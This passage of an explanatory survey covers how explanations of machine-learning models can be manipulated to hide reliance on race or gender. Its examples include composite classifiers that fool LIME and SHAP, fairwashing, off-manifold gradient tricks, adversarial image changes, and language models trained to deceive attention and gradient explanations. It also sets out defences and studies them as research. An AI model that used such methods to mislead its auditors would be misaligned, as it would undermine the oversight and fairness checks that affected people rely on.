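Hiding race depends heavily on how well the detector recognises altered copies. Slack and colleagues measured this by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if the detector catches most altered copies and raises few false alarms. On COMPAS, LIME still ranked race first when the detector was poor, but became very easy to fool once F1 passed 0.8. SHAP began to fail at around 0.45, but gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race from it completely. A high F1 is fairly easy to reach against LIME because its copies are so easy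 to recognise.

### Making the artificial inputs harder to recognise

The obvious fix is to query the classifier on more realistic inputs. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) treats LIME's random noise as the core problem and replaces it with samples from a generator network trained to imitate real records. *Better sampling in explanation methods* does something similar for SHAP and a related method, using generators fitted to the training data. It rejects the simpler idea of comparing each case only with similar real records, because real data sets are too sparse to give reliable explanations.

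Carmichael and Scheirer describe three more methods that reduce the deception by using more realistic inputs. One of them, a constrained version of LIME, works only on discrete data and needs an expert to write the constraints by hand. Another is a version of SHAP that draws on local reference data, but they consider it unclear whether its explanations are as good as ordinary SHAP's.

Their own defence leaves LIME and SHAP as they are and checks the classifier's answers. It assumes that similar records usually receive similar decisions. For each input, it finds the 15 most similar records in a realistic sample and computes

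$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}},$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the distance to the neighbours that received the same answer as the input and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to those that received the opposite one. If $d_{\text{same}}$ is 1 and $d_{\text{other}}$ is 3, the score is 0.75, and the answer looks normal. With the distances reversed, the score is 0.25, and the answer looks suspicious. If the altered copies have many more low scores than real records do, the classifier may be using a different rule for them.

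Carmichael and Scheirer report that this detected every composite without false alarms, provided that the auditor set the alarm threshold within a certain range. For SHAP, the range was wide. The gap between altered copies and real records was at most 0.00 for undisguised classifiers and at least 0.12 for composites. For LIME, the highest gap for an undisguised classifier was 0.11 and the lowest for a composite was 0.12. Both figures varied by about 0.01 between runs, which is as large as the margin between them. Carmichael and Scheirer could find this range because they knew which classifiers were composites, but a real auditor with one suspicious classifier would not know that.

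They also used the scores to repair explanations, by discarding altered copies with suspicious answers and generating replacements. On COMPAS, the correlation between LIME's ranking of the features and the features the classifier really used was 0.31 for the undisguised classifier, 0.10 for the composite with two decoys, and 0.31 again after the repair. The repair returned the hidden feature to first place in every setting except Communities and Crime with LIME and one decoy, where that feature, the share of white residents, rose only to second.

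The defence depends on the auditor having realistic records, which Carmichael and Scheirer admit can be expensive or difficult to collect. A small sample may be enough, since performance on COMPAS hardly fell when they used only 10% of the data. The auditor also has to submit many queries without making the company suspicious. Carmichael and Scheirer suggest mixing queries about different people, because a long run of near-identical records would reveal an audit. They did not test a company that uses its harmless rule only occasionally, and they cite work on heatmaps that found occasional manipulation hard to detect.

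Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, reproduced the COMPAS results and then tried to combine the strengths of the two methods by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combined explanations remained accurate until the detector's F1 reached about 0.75, and then got worse more gradually than LIME's. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it covers one data set and the detectors were built for LIME or for SHAP, never for the product, which Chauhan and colleagues say prevents a fair comparison. Regardless of the detector, if race has a LIME score of zero, the product is zero whatever its SHAP score, so a company that completely fools LIME also removes race from the combined explanation.

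An auditor with realistic records can expose classifiers this extreme by counting decisions by race, without any explanation method. Slack and colleagues' biased classifier for COMPAS labels every African-American defendant high risk and everyone else low risk, and the composite built to fool LIME gives real people the same labels. A count can't show whether a smaller gap comes from race itself or from a legitimate feature that correlates with race. Explanations are useful mainly for those less obvious cases, and Slack and colleagues did not test any.

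### When the company writes the explanation

So far the auditor has run the explanation method. A company may instead supply the explanation itself, and then it doesn't need to alter its model. Presenting an unfair model as fair through its explanations is called fairwashing. The term comes from *Fairwashing* (2019), which introduced LaundryML, an algorithm that searches for simple sets of rules that closely imitate an unfair model but look fairer than the model.

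In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), the same group, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, measured how far a company could take this. They trained several kinds of model on four data sets, then looked for simple stand-ins that were less than half as unfair. Logistic regression stand-ins agreed with the original models in more than 92% of cases for income data, 96% for bank marketing, 90% for credit default and 81% for COMPAS. The credit default result is less impressive because the original models had gaps of at most 0.04 on the four fairness measures. COMPAS is the serious test, because one neural network there predicted reoffending at rates 28 percentage points apart for African-American and Caucasian defendants. A stand-in with a gap of under 14 points still agreed with it more than 81% of the time.

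A regulator could not rely on poor agreement between a stand-in and the original model to detect fairwashing. Fairwashed stand-ins agreed with the models only slightly less often than stand-ins built without any fairness requirement. They also agreed about as well on people outside the group they were built for, and with models other than the one they targeted. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring how much unfairness varies among all the simple models that imitate the original well. If it varies widely, the company could have picked an explanation anywhere in that range.

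*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that a company may not need to target a particular explanation method, because a decision has no uniquely correct explanation, even within the limited information available to the algorithm. The company can therefore choose explanations that neither the affected person nor an examiner can contest.

This matters to regulators because laws increasingly call for explanations. Popoola and Sheppard read Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, though lawyers dispute this reading. They also cite the transparency requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act and American laws against discrimination in lending and housing.

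### How the fairness literature reads these results now

Popoola and Sheppard attribute fairwashing to a structural limit of black-box explanation rather than to clever attacks. They argue that any explanation method that can only submit inputs and observe outputs will give identical explanations for some fair model and some unfair one. Their proof sketch generalises Slack and colleagues' design, using a model that behaves unfairly on real cases and fairly on every input the auditor submits. They conclude that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness", meaning fairness in how a model reaches its decisions.

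The argument holds only if the model can distinguish the auditor's inputs from real cases. An auditor who submits real records, or copies that no detector can recognise, will get the model's real answers, and realistic-sampling defences try to achieve this. Popoola and Sheppard also argue that, because each person in the data has only one race, working out how a model would have treated someone had their race been different requires assumptions about how race affects income, address and everything else in the record. Better inputs would not remove the need for those assumptions.

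They describe a passed audit as "a lower bound on fairness, not a certificate". They are right that it is not a certificate, but "lower bound" is too generous, because by their own argument a system that passes can still be profoundly unfair. An audit that finds discrimination is evidence of it, but finding none could mean either that the model is fair or that its discrimination is well hidden.

Their recommendations include models that people can read directly, inspection of a model's weights and, for high-stakes decisions, training that builds fair explanations into the model. The last of these is an explanation penalty. In their own version, called GCIG, the training loss rises when integrated gradients give features different importance for different groups. For a linear model with weight $w_j$ on feature $j$, the penalty is

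$$\sum_j w_j^2\,(b_{1j} - b_{0j})^2,$$

where $b_{1j}$ and $b_{0j}$ are the feature's averages in the two groups, among people with the same true outcome. With the data fixed, training can lower this only by shrinking the weights on features that differ between the groups, so the model itself has to change. A deep network offers no such guarantee. Dimanov and colleagues' networks satisfied a penalty on the gradient for gender or race and still used that feature.

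## Why can two models agree on all the data and still be explained differently?

Two models agree on all the data if they give the same answers on all real inputs. Their gradient-based explanations can still differ, because the gradient at a real input also reflects how the score would change if the input moved slightly in a direction that no real input ever takes. Ordinary data don't determine how the score should change in those directions. Slack and colleagues' composite classifier used the same freedom when it applied a different rule to artificial records of people. Gradients can be manipulated this way even if nobody gives the model an artificial input.

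Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved this as a theorem in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, tested it on image classifiers and proposed a fix. Their loan example illustrates the idea with three numbers per applicant.

### A bank adds a redundant field

A bank scores loan applicants on gender (1 for a man, −1 for a woman) and income, scaled so that the highest income is 1. The score is 0.9 times gender plus 0.1 times income, and the logistic function turns it into a probability of getting the loan. The highest-earning woman scores −0.8, a probability of 0.31. A man with almost no income scores 0.9, a probability of 0.71. The bank lends when the probability is above one half, so it lends to every man and no woman. The gradient of the score, (0.9, 0.1), shows that gender is the main reason.

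The bank then adds a third field, taxes paid. Everyone pays 40% of their income, so 0.4 times income minus taxes is zero for every applicant. The bank can add any multiple of that expression to the score without changing anyone's result. Anders and colleagues add 1,000 times it:

$$0.9\,x_{\text{gender}} + 0.1\,x_{\text{income}} + 1000\,(0.4\,x_{\text{income}} - x_{\text{taxes}}) = 0.9\,x_{\text{gender}} + 400.1\,x_{\text{income}} - 1000\,x_{\text{taxes}}.$$

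The table compares the two models on the highest-earning woman, whose record is (−1, 1, 0.4). Each contribution is the model's weight for a field multiplied by her value for that field, which is how the explanation method gradient times input scores features.

| | Gender | Income | Taxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Altered weights | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 | |
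| Her contributions, original model | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Her contributions, altered model | −0.9 | 400.1 | −400 | −0.8 |

Both models reject her with the same score. Explanation charts usually show each feature's share of the total, ignoring signs. On such a chart, gender falls from 90% to about 0.1%, so the bank appears to decide on financial grounds. The trick depends on this scaling, because an auditor who saw the unscaled weights would find gender still at 0.9 and a very odd weight of −1000 on taxes.

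The altered model really is extremely sensitive to taxes, as its explanation indicates. If a woman with the top income had paid 0.401 in taxes instead of 0.4, her score would have dropped by a full point. But in this country everyone with the same income pays the same tax, and among people who can exist, the score depends only on gender. The gradient correctly describes the model's behavior on applicants who can't exist, and an auditor would naturally assume it applies to real applicants.

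### How the theorem generalises the trick

The bank needed a field that repeated another one, and images have far more of this redundancy. A digit drawn on a 28-by-28 grid is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, but most points in that space look like static. There are only a few ways to change a digit slightly and keep it looking real, such as tilting it or thickening its strokes. Researchers therefore often assume that real data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, called the data manifold. The directions that stay on the surface at a given point make up its tangent space. In the loan example, the surface is a flat plane in three dimensions, and the only direction perpendicular to it is (0, 0.4, −1).

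Let $d$ be the dimension of the surface and $D$ the dimension of the whole space. Anders and colleagues assume that the surface is smooth, that $d$ is much smaller than $D$ and that the gradient of the classifier $g$ is bounded. They prove that, for any choice of target explanation for each input, some function $\tilde g$ equals $g$ everywhere on the surface and has explanations that differ from the targets by a mean squared error of at most $d/D$. Training, validation and test data all lie on the surface, so the two functions have the same loss on all three. The proof covers the gradient map, gradient times input and a simple form of LRP.

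Most of the proof is a construction. Near any point of the surface, choose coordinates $(u, t)$, where $u$ holds the $d$ coordinates that run along the surface and $t$ holds the other $D-d$, which are all zero on it. If $f$ is the function on the surface, define

$$F(u, t) = f(u) + v(u)\cdot t.$$

$F$ equals $f$ on the surface because $t$ is zero there. The slopes of $F$ in the directions that leave the surface are the components of $v$, which can be anything. For example, suppose the data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane and $f = x_1^2$. The function $F = x_1^2 + 7x_2$ has the same values on that axis, but at (3, 0) its gradient is (6, 7), while the gradient of $f$ is (6, 0).

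On a curved surface, such coordinates usually exist only patch by patch. The proof covers the surface with overlapping patches and blends their functions using smooth weights that add up to 1 at every point. Every patch function equals $f$ on the surface, so the blend does too. The slopes of the weights cancel out because the weights' sum is constant, which leaves the chosen slopes.

If both maps are scaled so that no component is larger than 0.5 in absolute value, the squared error in any direction is at most 1. In the $D-d$ directions that leave the surface, the new gradient equals the target, so the error is zero. Only the other $d$ directions can contribute, so the mean squared error over all $D$ directions is at most $d/D$.

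This number is small for images. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) estimated the dimension of several popular image data sets and found it to be far below the number of pixels. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) quotes ranges of 7–13 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 13–26 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 26–43 for ImageNet. Dividing the top of each range by the number of input values gives a bound of about 0.017 for MNIST, 0.008 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0003 for ImageNet at its usual size. The estimates are rough. For CIFAR-10's bird photographs alone, the 2026 paper's estimates range from 16 to 34 depending on the method, but even 34 is only about 1% of the 3,072 input values.

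The bound is weaker than it looks, though, because the proof measures the maps in coordinates that follow the surface, while people look at maps pixel by pixel. Suppose images vary only in overall brightness, so $d = 1$, the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of brightness in any pixel, and the target map is −0.5 in every pixel. Any model that agrees with the original on these images must respond to brightness in the same way, so its gradient must average 0.5 across the pixels. Its mean squared error from the target is then at least 1, however many pixels there are. An owner can add any pattern at right angles to the data but cannot remove the part of the gradient that runs along the data. Similarly, the bank could not lower the 0.9 on gender and could only make it less prominent by adding larger values elsewhere.

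The theorem also establishes only which functions exist. It does not show that a network of a given size can compute such a function or that gradient descent will find one. Networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, are not smooth. Experiments are needed to determine whether real training produces such a function.

### What training finds in practice

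Anders and colleagues fine-tuned a network $\tilde g$, starting from the original $g$, to minimise

$$\sum_{x_i}\lVert g(x_i)-\tilde g(x_i)\rVert^2 + \gamma\sum_{x_i}\lVert h_{\tilde g}(x_i)-h^t\rVert^2,$$

where $h_{\tilde g}$ is the new network's explanation, $h^t$ is the target and $\gamma$ is 4. The target was the same for every image, a picture of the number 42. They used a small convolutional network on MNIST and on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), and the larger VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

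The first term trained these networks to reproduce the original network's output for every class, whereas Heo and colleagues trained theirs only to keep classifying photographs correctly. Matching every output is much better evidence that the two networks agree.

The manipulated explanations closely resembled the target on test images, with a structural similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical images. Anders and colleagues report an accuracy change of about 0.2 percent and a mean squared error of the order of 0.001 between the class probabilities of the original and manipulated networks. The results vary by data set. Each range below covers four networks, manipulated for the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP.

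| | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Error between the two networks' probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.97 | 98.84–98.96 | 0.0011–0.0013 |
| FashionMNIST | 94.72 | 94.48–94.68 | 0.00004–0.00015 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.47 | 91.53–92.08 | 0.0065–0.0093 |

CIFAR-10 is the only one of the three datasets with realistic photographs. Accuracy there fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points, and the output error was six to nine times the headline figure. The accuracy loss was still smaller than the average for Heo and colleagues' networks on ImageNet, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison. The CIFAR-10 result fits the theorem only approximately because the networks nearly, but not exactly, agree. A single manipulated network also produced the fake map under the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, so comparing those three methods would not have exposed the manipulation.

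Gradients can point mostly away from the data even without an attacker. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, used an image generator to build a version of MNIST whose images lie on a known 10-dimensional surface in a 1,024-dimensional space. They trained a network on it in the ordinary way and measured the fraction of the gradient's length that lay along the surface. The average was 0.31, compared with about 0.1 for a random direction. Because lengths combine by their squares, only about a tenth of the gradient's squared length lay along the surface. The fraction rose quickly early in training, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely.

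Bordt and colleagues also proved that perfect accuracy does not prevent this. They constructed a classification problem in which the classifier with the widest margin makes no errors, yet its gradient lies along the surface for about half the inputs and at right angles to it for the other half. A small two-layer network trained on the problem showed the same pattern.

If so much of the gradient is arbitrary, it is surprising that the saliency maps of ordinary networks look as sensible as they do. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, suggest that a classifier's raw scores also act as a rough model of what images in each class look like, and that the gradient reflects this model. They added a training term that pulled the implied model towards the real distribution of images. The gradient maps became more structured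 and explained the network better on their tests, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR with 100 classes) fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Pushing the implied model away from the real distribution made the maps worse. If they are right, a sensible-looking map for an elephant image may show what a typical elephant looks like more than how the network tells elephants from other animals.

### Projecting the gradient onto the data

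Anders and colleagues fix this by discarding the part of the gradient that points off the surface. The new explanation is $P\,\nabla g(x)$, where $P$ projects vectors onto the tangent space at $x$.

Two models that agree on the surface must have the same projected gradient. Along any path on the surface, both models produce the same scores, so their scores change at the same rate. That rate is the gradient's component along the path. The two gradients therefore have the same component in every direction along the surface.

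In the loan example, projecting means subtracting the component along (0, 0.4, −1). For weights $w$ and $n = (0, 0.4, -1)$, that is

$$Pw = w - \frac{w\cdot n}{n\cdot n}\,n, \qquad n\cdot n = 1.16.$$

For the original weights (0.9, 0.1, 0), $w\cdot n$ is 0.04, and subtracting 0.0345 times $n$ leaves about (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). For the altered weights (0.9, 400.1, −1000), $w\cdot n$ is 1160.04, and subtracting 1000.0345 times $n$ leaves the same three numbers, so gender again has the largest weight. Multiplying these weights by the highest-earning woman's values gives −0.9, 0.086 and 0.014, which still add up to −0.8.

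With images, the surface the data lie on is unknown, so the auditor has to estimate it. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a 30-dimensional flat plane through an image's nearest neighbours in the training set. This failed on CIFAR-10, because an image's nearest neighbours were different pictures rather than slight variations of it. For each class, they instead trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. They estimated the tangent directions from how the rebuilt image changes as the code changes. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, for photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. They describe doing the same for ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging.

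Projecting the maps of the manipulated networks mostly removed the fake 42 and left maps that looked much like the original network's projected map. The projected maps were also less noisy. To give the attack a better chance, the researchers then trained networks on FashionMNIST to fake the projected map directly, first with the usual weight of 4 on the explanation term and then with 9. Projected maps resisted both attempts considerably better than ordinary maps resisted the standard attack. This is good evidence for small grey images but weak evidence for large photographs, where the surface is harder to estimate.

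A small error in the auditor's estimate can change the explanation a lot. Suppose the auditor of the loan model believes the tax rate is 41%, which is one point off. The projection of the altered weights is then about (0.9, −8.5, −3.5), so the explanation again ranks income and taxes above gender. Such a small error has this effect because the bank's added term is so large. The owner of an image classifier could try the same thing by adding a very steep slope just off the surface and hoping that the auditor's estimate is slightly tilted.

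Projection also leaves raw class scores open to the loophole that Piland and colleagues describe, which Srinivas and Fleuret had pointed out five years earlier. Adding the same quantity to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if that quantity varies along the surface, it changes the projected gradient of each score. The proof that two models share a projected gradient assumes that they share the scores being explained. An auditor who knows only that two networks give the same probabilities should therefore project the gradient of a difference between class scores.

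### The price of a robust explanation

A model's behaviour on the data completely determines its projected gradient, so two models that agree on the data have the same projected gradient. This defeats the bank's trick, but it also hides honest differences between models. For example, another bank's model might ignore income and use taxes instead, with weights (0.9, 0, 0.25). Because 0.25 times 0.4 is 0.1, it gives every applicant the same score as the original model. Its projected gradient is also (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), even though the original model never uses taxes and this one never uses income.

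Projection also weakens the argument for training on explanations. Of the two models, one reads $x_1$ and the other reads $x_2$, and these features are always equal. A penalty on the ordinary gradient could favor one model over the other. After projection, both gradients are (0.5, 0.5), so a penalty on the projected gradient would add the same amount to both losses and would not favor either model. Projection removes the part of the gradient that distinguished the models, which a model's owner can change without changing any answer on real data.

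A penalty on the projected gradient could still affect what the model learns, because a training set is a finite sample of points on the surface and doesn't determine the model's answers between them. For example, the penalty could discourage a score from changing when a digit tilts slightly. But training on realistic examples of tilted digits would have the same effect, and producing them is often easier than estimating a surface.

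The information that the projection discards can also matter. If the government raises the tax rate to 41%, the original bank model behaves as before, since it gives taxes no weight. The altered model gives the highest-earning woman −10.8 and the highest-earning man −9, and it rejects every man whose income is more than about 9% of the maximum. This danger was visible in the raw gradient, as a weight of −1000, but not in the projected gradient. Which explanation is better therefore depends on whether the model will ever be used on inputs unlike its training data.

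SHAP users face a similar choice about how to fill in missing features. The usual version draws values from background data, which can produce unrealistic records, so its scores depend partly on the model's output for them. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) altered a model only in regions where data are scarce. The true model did not use the second of its two features, but after the alteration the usual version of SHAP ranked that feature above the first for more than half the data points. The alternative is to fill in missing features with values that typically go with the known ones, which keeps the records realistic.

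Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show a drawback of the realistic version of SHAP. They trained a linear model on survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The model never received body mass index. When body mass index was included in the explanation, the realistic version still gave it credit because it correlates with the features the model uses. Chen and colleagues point out that this can help detect a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature its developers removed. However, it misleads anyone who wants to know which features the model uses.

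They also tested which version helps people more. On records from a loan website, they ranked each applicant's features by each version and set up to ten of the top features to their average values, one at a time. The version faithful to the model reduced the predicted risk of default much faster, because the realistic version ranked some features highly that the model ignored. In a second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and checked which ranking found those genes. The realistic version did better here, because a scientist wants to find the genes that affect the response, not whichever of several correlated genes one model happened to use.

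*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) shows that, in the realistic version, a model's explanation approaches a description of how informative each feature is about the outcome as the model's predictions approach the true probabilities in the data. Any two perfect models therefore get the same explanation, however they work inside. Bordt and colleagues would accept part of that. They argue that an attribution with no meaningful relation to the data isn't an explanation, even if the model is very sensitive to the features it highlights. But they also argue that alignment with the data isn't sufficient, since a random direction along the data manifold would pass that test and has nothing to do with the model. For a developer who wants to change how a model reasons, whether a heatmap depends on that reasoning matters much more than whether it has recognizable structure, so Chen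 and colleagues' distinction seems more useful.

### Changing the image instead of the model

Explanations can also change while the model stays the same. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and looked for tiny pixel changes that would alter the saliency map but not the predicted class. When they shifted every pixel up or down by 8 at random, the 1,000 most important pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average for each of three explanation methods. Changes designed to alter the map had a much larger effect. In one example, the map for a trailer truck moved to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb.

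Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the explanation map in advance. They took pairs of ImageNet photographs and altered one in each pair until its map matched the other's, so that the network's explanation for a dog could look like its explanation for a cat. They tested 100 images for each of six explanation methods. The predicted class never changed, the network's output typically changed by around 0.001, and the alterations were hard to see.

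Two models can agree on all the data and still be explained differently because a network's gradient can change sharply while its output stays the same. For example, a ReLU network can compute the larger of two numbers, $\max(x_1, x_2)$. At (1.001, 1) the output is 1.001 and the gradient is (1, 0), so a gradient-based explanation credits only the first feature. At the almost identical input (1, 1.001), the output is still 1.001, but the gradient is (0, 1), so the explanation credits only the second. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes such a network's output as flat pieces joined together, with a gradient that is constant on each piece and jumps at the joins.

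Dombrowski and colleagues give a bound on how far the map can move. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient always points at a right angle to it. If the direction of the gradient is the explanation $h$, and someone moves from $p_0$ to $p$ along this surface, then

$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0)\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's strongest curvature and $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path along it. On a circle of radius 0.01, for example, the curvature is 100, and a walk of less than 0.016 turns the perpendicular by 90 degrees. The joins in a ReLU network are infinitely sharp bends, so the bound applies only after rounding them off.

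That suggests a fix, which is to replace each ReLU with a smooth curve, but only when computing the explanation. In the example above, a curve with the bend width that Dombrowski and colleagues recommend gives both inputs a gradient of almost exactly (0.5, 0.5). In their experiments, smoothing restored the original maps and was still much harder to fool when they attacked it directly. It needs one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one of each for every one of its 10 to 50 noisy copies. The two methods are closely related, and Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for a one-layer network, smoothing equals SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies and a particular kind of noise. This may help explain why Heo and colleagues found SmoothGrad so hard to fool by retraining.

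Smoothing has a drawback similar to that of projection, because the stable explanation (0.5, 0.5) describes a slightly different function from the one the network computes. At any one input, the network's function depends on a single feature.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the number of pixels. For a model with one layer of weights $w$, a change of size $\epsilon$ in every pixel can alter each importance score by a proportion that grows with the sum of the absolute weights. If the squared weights sum to 1 and all the weights are equal in size, that sum is 28 for a 784-pixel image and about 388 for an ImageNet photograph. In their experiments, the smaller CIFAR-10 images were harder to disturb than the ImageNet ones. But the one-layer argument doesn't explain why maps move, because every score changes by the same proportion and the map looks the same after scaling.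 For credit to shift from one feature to another, the network needs several units that respond to different features, as in the example with the larger of two numbers.

They also stress that each saliency map correctly reports how sensitive the network is at the input it was computed for, a point often lost when others cite them. The maps differ because the network's sensitivity changes between nearly identical inputs, so their result shows fragile networks more than broken explanation methods. Later work found similar fragility beyond photograph classifiers. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) manipulated the explanation maps of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, while preserving its predictions. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (2026) did the same to networks that distinguish real from fake audio, and found that some designs were much more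 resistant than others.

Because of this fragility, a training penalty on the gradient at one input may constrain the model very little at nearby inputs. Suppose a developer wants the model that computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$ to stop using $x_1$, and penalises the gradient for $x_1$ at the training example (1, 1.001). That gradient is already zero, so the penalty does not change the model. At (1.001, 1), which is almost identical to the training example, the output still depends on $x_1$ alone.

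## Can attention weights, feature visualisations and circuits be manipulated too?

Researchers have manipulated all three, as well as the gradients of language models, usually reducing the model's accuracy by about a percentage point or less. The manipulations exploit different weaknesses, and the weakness affects whether an auditor can expose the manipulation by intervening on the model, which means changing an input or an internal part and observing the effect on the output.

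### Attention weights

Many language models combine information from different words through a mechanism called attention. The model computes a weight $\alpha_i$ for each word's vector $v_i$ and passes the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$ to the next stage. The weights add up to 1 and are easy to display, so people often treat them as a measure of how much each word influenced the prediction.

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to put almost no weight on words that the models needed. For each task they chose a set of forbidden words, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

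$$-\lambda \log(1 - A),$$

where $A$ is the total attention weight on the forbidden words. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is about 2.3 if those words receive 90% of the weight and 0.01 if they receive 1%. The penalty contains no false target like Heo and colleagues' border mask. A well-meaning developer who wanted a model to ignore gender might write the same one.

The models did four classification tasks. The first was to tell surgeons from other physicians in short biographies, after the researchers had removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons to encourage bias. The second was to identify a person's gender in Wikipedia biographies that the researchers had labelled from the pronouns alone. The third was to judge film reviews that had an unrelated Wikipedia sentence attached, with the whole review forbidden. The fourth was to predict university admission from reference letters,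 with the student's rank and percentile forbidden. The table shows some of the results with $\lambda = 1$, in per cent. The first accuracy column is for models trained on text without the forbidden words. BiLSTM is an older kind of network that reads text word by word in both directions, and BERT is a transformer. BERT computes many sets of attention weights in parallel, and its attention figures are for the set with the most weight on forbidden words.

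| Task and model | Accuracy without the words | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, manipulated | Weight on the words, ordinary | Weight on the words, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 50.3 | under 0.01 |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3 | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | under 0.000001 |
| Film reviews, BiLSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 61.0 | 77.7 | 0.07 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 90.2 | 96.2 | under 0.001 |
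| Reference letters, BERT | 68.2 | 74.7 | 75.9 | 28.9 | under 0.01 |

The gender task gives the clearest evidence that the models still used the forbidden words. A BiLSTM that couldn't see pronouns reached 63.3% accuracy, so one that reached 100% must have used them. On film reviews, the BiLSTM's accuracy fell by 16 points. Pruthi and colleagues suspect it had too few parameters to satisfy both terms of the loss.

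To find out how the models did this, they took the trained gender classifiers and set the attention weights on the pronouns to zero. The BiLSTM still classified over 99% of biographies correctly. Each word's vector already contains information about neighbouring words before the BiLSTM applies attention, so the gender information reached the output through the other words. The accuracy of a simpler model, which applied attention directly to separate word vectors, fell to about 50%. This model could not pass information between words, and training had instead made the pronouns' vectors longer. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 contributes as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

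Pruthi and colleagues wrote only the penalty, and gradient descent produced both workarounds. In tasks such as reversing a sequence, where the researchers knew which input word determined each output word, the workaround varied with the model's random starting parameters. Some models moved the attention weight one or two positions away from the right word, and others put all of it on the first position. On sequence reversal, the weight on the right words fell from 94.1% to 0.01%, while accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.8%. The quality score for English-to-German translation fell more, from 24.4 to 20.6, though a model with no attention scored only 14.9.

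The manipulated weights also misled people. Three graduate students judged 50 occupation predictions for each version of the attention weights. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary weights and none when they saw manipulated ones, although both models relied on gender. They rated the manipulated weights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 against 3.00 out of 4). The sample was very small, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

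### Gradients in language models

Gradients can be manipulated too, though this might seem harder than manipulating one layer's attention weights because gradients depend on all of a model's parameters. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) combined a BERT classifier with a smaller network, which they call a facade. They trained the facade to give every class the same probability for any text while having a large gradient at chosen words, then added its outputs to the classifier's. The facade barely affects the predictions but dominates the gradient.

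A function that oscillates fast enough can have a steep slope even though its value is almost constant. For example, $0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays between −0.01 and 0.01, but its slope at zero is 10. Adding it to a classifier's score would hardly change any answers, but at zero the added slope would be much larger than an ordinary slope of 1.

The two networks fit into one whose weight matrices hold each network's weights in a separate block, with zeros elsewhere. The merged network is the size of a standard larger version of BERT and runs on the same code. Its owner could hide the blocks by shuffling the rows and columns.

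On film reviews, the merged model gave the same answer as the original 99% of the time. In one version, the facade had large gradients at stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"). The highest-scoring word in the gradient map was a stop word in 13.9% of reviews before the merger and 97.2% after it, while accuracy fell only from 92.7% to 92.2%. On question answering, the manipulation was weaker and reduced accuracy more. The highest-scoring word was a stop word in 40.8% of cases, up from 12.1%, and the share of exactly correct answers fell from 77.0% to 73.4%.

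SmoothGrad, which Heo and colleagues found hard to fool, failed here almost as badly as the simple gradient. Integrated gradients mostly resisted, although Dimanov and colleagues and Anders and colleagues had fooled it. This may be because the oscillating function's average slope between 0 and 1 is at most 0.01, so averaging along a long path cancels most of the facade's contribution. SmoothGrad's noisy copies are probably too close to the input for this cancellation to happen. Integrated gradients became easier to fool when Wang and colleagues first trained the original model to have small gradients. With the facade that targeted the first word, it then ranked that word highest in 47.8% of reviews, up from 2.2%. Wang and colleagues expect LIME and SHAP to be unaffected, since those methods use only the model's outputs.

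They also tried training a single model on its own gradients, as Heo and colleagues did with image classifiers, but in preliminary experiments this noticeably reduced accuracy. Their result therefore shows that a language model with misleading gradients is easy to build, but it is weaker evidence about whether ordinary training against a gradient penalty would produce one.

### Pictures of what excites a neuron

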